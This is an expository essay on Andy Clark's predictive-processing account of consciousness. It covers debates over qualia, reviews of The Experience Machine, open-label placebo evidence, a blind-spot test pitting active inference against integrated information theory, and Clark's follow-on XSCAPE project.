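In *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, François Kammerer doubts that certainty can explain what Clark and colleagues use it to explain. He argues that people are not completely certain of their experiences. In a long-standing thought experiment, a student joining a fraternity is shown a razor, blindfolded and told that his throat is about to be cut. He feels something on his throat and screams in pain, then realises a moment later that he felt only the cold of an icicle. He would presumably admit that he had been wrong about what he felt. Some philosophers also deny that anyone has experiences in the usual philosophical sense, which would be odd if the brain's design made such doubts impossible.

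Near-certainty avoids these cases, but it is not enough to make something seem mysterious or directly present. Kammerer is nearly certain that he has two hands and that he is not the Queen of the United Kingdom, and neither fact seems deeply mysterious to anyone. People are completely certain that 1 + 1 = 2, yet numbers do not seem directly present to them as a pain does.

Clark and colleagues can partly answer this, since they never relied on certainty alone. The belief that one has two hands is about the world, so it leaves no gap between a certain appearance and an uncertain fact, and arithmetic does not arise from the middle levels of perception. But Kammerer asks why experiences seem to be directly present and to reveal their full nature. Being sure that one is having an experience is different from thinking that the experience reveals its full nature. *Bayesing Qualia* explains the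 gap between appearance and world better than it explains why experiences seem this way.

Chalmers says a full solution should also explain why some people do not share the puzzlement. In a survey of professional philosophers that he ran with David Bourget, 56% accepted that the mind is physical and 27% rejected it. Philosophers reflect on their experience more than most people, so if reflection produces the puzzle, we might expect more of them to be dualists. Reflection could still produce the puzzle if many of the 56% feel drawn to dualism but resist it. Chalmers thinks some do, but the survey did not measure this.

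### Whether qualia are real

Readers of *Bayesing Qualia* have disagreed about whether it accepts that qualia exist. On The Philosophy Forum, a user named Isaac took the paper to explain only why people might think they have qualia. Another user, Michael, replied with a line from its conclusion, that the account "is realist in that it identifies qualia with distinctive mid-level sensory states". Yet in a talk published in June of the same year, Clark called his view illusionist "in some ways" and said he did not think qualia were real.

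The two statements are compatible if "qualia" means something different in each. The paper uses the word for the brain's confident mid-level inferences, such as that something is red, and these are real. In the talk, Clark denied that there is anything beyond perception, action, bodily sensation and the self-model that has the special nature people attribute to redness. He wanted to be a realist about all of those and an illusionist only about the extra item. Someone who uses "qualia" in the usual philosophical way should therefore count him as an illusionist. The realist wording makes the view easier to accept, but the view still leaves out what most defenders of qualia want.

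Chalmers is one of those defenders. He is more sympathetic to illusionism than to most other views that treat the mind as purely physical, but he thinks that consciousness is real and that explaining people's judgments about it does not solve the hard problem. Clark expected him to object that the puzzled robot might fool everyone, including itself, and still have no experiences.

In *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?*, Chalmers (2020) replied to 39 commentaries on his article. According to Kammerer, he counted the approach of Schwarz and of Clark and colleagues, along with Kammerer's own, "among the most promising strategies" for solving the meta-problem. That praise concerns the explanation of why people find consciousness puzzling, and Chalmers can accept the whole mechanism while still holding that the hard problem remains.

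Clark holds that once someone has explained all the real dimensions of experience and why people find it puzzling, nothing is left to solve. Chalmers's most direct answer is that people obviously do have experiences, so any theory that denies it must be false. Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that this appeal to obviousness lacks the support it needs. Clark could add that his account predicts this obviousness, since a brain that works as he describes would find its own qualia obvious whether or not it had any.

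He could also use a problem that Chalmers himself has raised. If a physical mechanism fully explains why people believe in qualia, and qualia have no part in it, then the belief would be true only by luck. *Consciousness and Coincidence* (Pautz 2020) develops this problem and considers illusionism as one response. But Chalmers suggests that consciousness may play a part in the mechanism, or that the mechanism may give rise to consciousness, and in either case the belief might be true without luck. The argument makes people's puzzlement poor evidence for qualia, but it does not show that qualia do not exist.

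In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy stays neutral on the hard problem and thinks the science can continue without resolving it. Even if the problem is only apparent, researchers still have to explain why experience has a point of view, why it seems to flow, and how it can continue in dreams with little sensory input.

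## What went into The Experience Machine, and how the theory has been tested

When the team filed its final report, it expected Clark's book to appear in 2022, but Pantheon published the American edition of *The Experience Machine* (Clark, 2023) on 2 May 2023. Clark opens the book with a time when he was waiting to speak at a science festival in London and felt his phone buzz in his pocket, although he had left it under the podium in airplane mode. He suggests that years of carrying a phone had taught his brain to expect frequent buzzing, and that nerves helped produce the sensation.

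The first half of the book follows the project fairly closely. It introduces predictive processing, then turns to psychiatry and neurology in chapter 2. The team's work on bodily prediction had led to computational psychiatry, which uses computer models of the mind to understand mental illness. According to CORDIS, the book is one place where Clark discusses this link. Chapter 3, "Action as Self-Fulfilling Prediction", and chapter 4, "Predicting the Body", match the subjects of the first two sub-projects.

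Clark devotes much less space to the self-prediction that the project is named after. He discusses it in an interlude on the hard problem. Going by his contents list, the interlude fills 14 of the 214 pages between the start of chapter 1 and the appendix, while chapter 6, on minds and their tools, fills 34.

In Reason's *Is the Human Brain a Prediction Machine?*, Brian Keeley liked *The Experience Machine* but complained that it neglects conscious experience. Clark proposes in the book's interlude that consciousness may come from a predictive mind making predictions about its own predictions, which he admits is "highly speculative". Keeley found the discussion too short to show what Clark was proposing, let alone whether it was likely to be true.

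In *The experience machine*, a review for an Italian journal of philosophy and psychology, Giovacchini (2025) thought the brevity understandable in a general survey. He also found the treatment of the self limited, and wanted to know whether the brain's predictive model could explain the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions. Deane had worked on this question during the project, but a reader who knows only the book could easily think the team had not studied it.

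### Tools as parts of a mind

The book also includes an idea that Clark and Chalmers proposed in 1998, long before the project, that tools can be parts of a person's mind. They argued that if people would call a process mental when it happened in the brain, they should also call it mental when it happens elsewhere. On this view, someone who once memorised phone numbers and now keeps them on a phone has moved part of their memory into the phone.

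To count as part of the mind, a tool has to be about as available and as trusted as biological memory. On the podcast Mindscape, shortly before the book came out, Clark said that a notebook in the basement would not count, because its owner could not rely on having it whenever a problem came up. He also said that he and Chalmers had meant the idea to cover unconscious processing. This partly answers another of Keeley's complaints, that Clark hardly mentions consciousness when he discusses tools.

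Clark thinks predictive processing supports the idea that tools can be part of the mind. A predictive brain estimates what it is uncertain about and looks for ways to find out, wherever the information is stored. In terms of expected free energy, remembering a number and looking it up both have epistemic value, so the brain can compare them and pick the easier one. But this applies just as well to asking a stranger for directions, and few people would call the stranger part of their mind. Whether a tool counts as part of the mind therefore depends mostly on whether it is constantly available and trusted, a requirement that does not come from predictive processing.

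Clark conceded on the podcast that arguing from similar functions ends in "a kind of stalemate". He finds a moral argument more persuasive. Some people with mild dementia manage well with a smartphone or a carefully arranged home, and Clark thinks judging their abilities without these aids would be an injustice, like assessing someone with a prosthetic leg after taking the leg away. One could agree with him about how to treat such people and still deny that the phone is part of anyone's mind.

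### Symptoms that follow expectations

Clark developed the medical side of the book further in *Hacking the Predictive Mind* (2024), a paper for Friston's 65th birthday. He discusses functional disorders, in which people have real symptoms such as paralysis, tremor or blindness but no damage or disease to explain them. These disorders make up about 16% of new outpatient referrals to neurologists.

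Some of these patients have a blind area in the middle of their vision that stays the same width at every distance. Damage to the eye or brain would instead block a fixed angle of view, so a blind area 10 cm wide at half a metre would be 30 cm wide at a metre and a half. Clark concludes that the blindness has the shape the patient's brain expects. He insists that the patients are not faking, since they neither choose the expectation nor know about it.

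In Clark's account, the brain gives far too much precision to a prediction of blindness or tremor, which then overwhelms the evidence from the senses. Attention is supposed to raise precision, so distracting patients should weaken their symptoms. Functional tremors do often vanish when patients attend to something else, while tremors from structural disease do not. This difference supports the claim about precision better than the shape of the blind area does, because any theory in which people's ideas about illness can affect their symptoms could explain the shape.

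Clark also describes a teenager who woke up blind after spending long periods in dark rooms to avoid migraines. Her neurologist, Jon Stone, pointed out that she was making eye contact and copying his gestures, and used magnetic pulses to make her see flashes of light. She recovered completely. Clark admits that nobody can prove the treatment was responsible.

### Placebos that patients know about

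In the last chapter, Clark looks at ways to "hack" the predictive brain by changing one's expectations to change one's experience. Before a talk, he tells himself that the rush of adrenaline means his body is ready to perform. He also covers virtual reality and the controlled use of psychedelic drugs. Researchers have run dozens of trials of a simpler method, the open-label or "honest" placebo, in which patients knowingly take a treatment with no active ingredient.

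In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues tested placebo pills on 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. One group took the pills knowing they were placebos, and a control group did not take them. By Clark's account, 59% of the placebo group improved by a clinically significant amount, against 35% of the control group. That is about one extra patient improving for every four who took the pills. Clark writes that the pills doubled the rate of improvement, but 59% is only about 1.7 times 35%.

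He also reports a 2016 trial of 83 people with chronic lower back pain. Those who knowingly took a placebo reported a 30% fall in their usual pain and a 29% fall in disability, compared with a 9% fall in usual pain and no change in disability among those who stayed on their usual medication.

These results are impressive for an inert pill, but patients in such trials know which group they are in. People who volunteer for a new treatment and don't get it may be disappointed, which could make their reports more negative and the placebo look more effective.

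Later evidence points to a smaller effect. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants in total. It measured the effect as the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, the usual spread of participants' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

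| Trials or outcomes | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| Patients with a diagnosed condition | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| People without one | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| What participants reported | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective measurements | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means the average patient on an honest placebo does better than about 68% of the control group. Two earlier meta-analyses of patients had put the effect at 0.72 and 0.88, and the larger figure would raise that share to 81%. Fendel and colleagues suspect that the early estimates were too high because researchers published positive results sooner and some early trials were weaker. But most of the newer trials had fewer than 100 participants, and only two of the 60 had a low risk of bias.

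The most important result for Clark's argument is that honest placebos changed what people said about their health but had no clear effect on measurements of their bodies or behaviour. Only five of the objective measurements came from trials with patients, so an effect could still turn up.

Deceptive placebos affect the body. Drugs that block the body's own opioids also block placebo pain relief. In one study of Parkinson's disease that Clark describes, patients received four doses of a real drug and then an injection of salt water, and cells deep in the brain responded as strongly to the salt water as to the drug. But placebos do not slow the death of neurons that drives the disease, a limit Clark emphasises. He also warns that sellers of alternative therapies could exploit the science.

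### Hidden predictions and conscious beliefs

Clark argues that a pill can work on someone who knows it is inert because the relevant predictions are not beliefs that people could state. Through a lifetime of taking medicine and feeling better, the brain has learned to expect relief from pills, even those labeled as placebos.

This answer is complicated by the fact that in most of these trials, researchers tell patients the pill is inert but also give them a conscious reason to expect improvement. Kaptchuk's standard script tells patients that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body responds automatically, that they don't need a positive attitude, and that they must take the pills faithfully. Fendel and colleagues found an effect of 0.38 when researchers used some such encouragement and 0.11 when they did not. Only eight comparisons were without encouragement, and the difference could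 be due to chance (p = 0.14). If the difference is real, spoken explanations matter a good deal, and the habit of taking pills may do little alone.

In *Review of Andy Clark, The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Zoe Drayson points out that researchers have usually kept the brain's unconscious predictions separate from people's conscious estimates. Clark wants to bring them together, for example by explaining affirmations and visualisation as ways of reducing prediction error. But he acknowledges that nobody has explained how conscious expectations affect unconscious ones.

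Drayson also thinks that some of Clark's advice sounds close to "manifestation", the popular belief that imagining success helps bring it about. She quotes his line that "Realistic optimism is thus the order of the day." Clark later warns against pseudoscience, which addresses the danger of misreading, but the missing explanation is a more serious problem for the book. Without it, readers cannot use the theory to work out which conscious efforts will change a hidden prediction and which will be useless.

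### Looking for predictions in the brain

Some experiments on pain come closer than the placebo trials to testing the mechanism that predictive processing proposes. In one that Clark describes, volunteers received cues about how painful a heat stimulus would be before they felt it. When the cue was reliable, strong heat hurt more and mild heat hurt less. Both effects disappeared when the cue was unreliable. The precision-weighted average predicts this result, because an unreliable expectation should have little weight.

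In another experiment, volunteers learnt to associate abstract shapes with pictures of high or low temperatures, then received the same heat after every shape. They reported more pain after the "hot" shapes. A pattern of brain activity that researchers use as a marker of physical pain also rose and fell depending on the shape, which makes it less likely that people were merely saying what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. The volunteers took their own sensations as proof that the shapes predicted the heat, and this strengthened the expectation.

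Still, a brain could weigh expectations against evidence without working the way predictive processing describes. In the usual version of the theory, separate groups of neurons carry the predictions and the errors. Kevin Walsh, David McGovern, Clark and Redmond O'Connell reviewed the evidence for this, using recordings from humans and other animals, in a 2020 article that CORDIS lists among the project's flagship publications. They acknowledged that the evidence was limited, partly because it is hard to test predictions that other theories do not share.

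Studies of repeated images show why the theory is hard to test. Neurons in the visual system respond less when an image appears again. A predictive theorist can say that the second image was expected and so caused less error, but neurons also respond less simply because they have just been active. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to make repetition surprising, for instance by training people to expect a change. Even if the response then depends on surprise, that does not show that separate neurons carry the errors.

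### A test at the blind spot

Supporters of a theory and their rivals can also test it by agreeing in advance on an experiment for which they predict different results. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such collaboration. The team includes Friston, Hohwy and Lars Muckli, one of XSPECT's original collaborators. It also includes Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, a rival theory on which the quality of an experience depends on the structure of causes and effects within a system such as the brain.

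Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The part of the visual cortex that corresponds to this spot gets no direct input from that eye, but people do not notice a hole even with the other eye closed. The theories differ on whether the gap still affects how people experience the space around it.

According to integrated information theory, the experience of space comes from the grid-like network of connections in the visual cortex. Less cortex corresponds to the blind spot, so the space there may seem smaller. Under active inference, the brain's model of the scene should make up for the gap. Spatial judgments should then be right on average but more variable, because the eye samples that region poorly. The collaboration is also testing neurorepresentationalism, a related predictive theory from the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz. It implies that input from the surrounding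 area will largely compensate, though a small distortion could remain.

Suppose two dots are 10 degrees apart, one on each side of the blind spot. If integrated information theory is right, people might judge the distance between them to be the same as 9.5 degrees elsewhere in the visual field (9.5 is an invented figure). If active inference is right, their judgments should average 10 degrees but vary more than usual.

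The researchers planned three experiments with 32 participants each, in Glasgow and Toronto. Participants judge the distance between dots, the size of circles and the curve of a moving path. Red and green glasses let the researchers show the shapes to one eye at a time, so they can compare judgments at one eye's blind spot with judgments at the same place through the other eye, which can see there. An eye tracker stops a trial if the participant looks away from the centre.

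The protocol contains only simulated results. The researchers were still collecting data when they wrote it and expected results by the end of 2025. Earlier studies found little or no distortion around the blind spot, though they were testing a different idea. If the new experiments also find none, integrated information theory will have failed a prediction that its founder helped to set. The same result would be weaker evidence for predictive processing than against integrated information theory, because many theories of vision allow the brain to compensate for a gap. None of the three tasks tests Clark's claims about the body and the self.

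### Nave's challenge to the free energy principle

Nave, who came from the project, is one of the strongest critics of the mathematics behind active inference. In her later book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), she argues that the free energy principle, which applies to steam-engine governors as well as to animals, cannot explain what is distinctive about living things.

Nave objects that a governor's parts stay the same while it works, whereas an organism has to keep rebuilding itself out of new material or it dies. She thinks a theory about how systems remain in a stable set of states doesn't account for this, and so doesn't explain why anything matters to a living creature.

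If she is right, the project loses part of its explanation of where a creature's needs come from, because it described those needs as expectations the body must fulfil. Its account of perception would be less affected, because whether the visual system predicts its input is a question about brains and does not depend on whether the same mathematics defines life.

### From the predictive brain to its surroundings

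Clark's next large project, XSCAPE, or Material Minds, took up the part of the book about tools. It grew out of contacts he made with archaeologists and vision scientists while working on culture and the predictive mind for XSPECT. The six-year project has €10 million from the European Research Council, and Sussex's share is €1.7 million, according to the University of Sussex's *XSCAPE Material Minds Project*. Clark is one of four lead investigators, with the archaeologists Felipe Criado-Boado and Johannes Müller and the vision scientist Luis Martínez.

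XSCAPE's researchers want to know how buildings, roads and objects, from pottery to smartphones, change the way people think and pay attention. Their plan includes 41 case studies in societies ranging from Amazonian hunter-gatherers to present-day European cities. The Sussex group contributes computer simulations based on active inference. In an early simulation described on XSCAPE's website, agents learned habits of looking from the decorations on ancient vases, and these habits affected how well they did on a simple visual task.

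The two grants share some publications. CORDIS's *Material Minds* also lists *The Experience Machine* as an XSCAPE publication, along with *Expecting some Action* and the later false-heartbeat study. The list includes Clark's recent work on whether generative AI can extend a mind, which applies the old argument about notebooks to chatbots.
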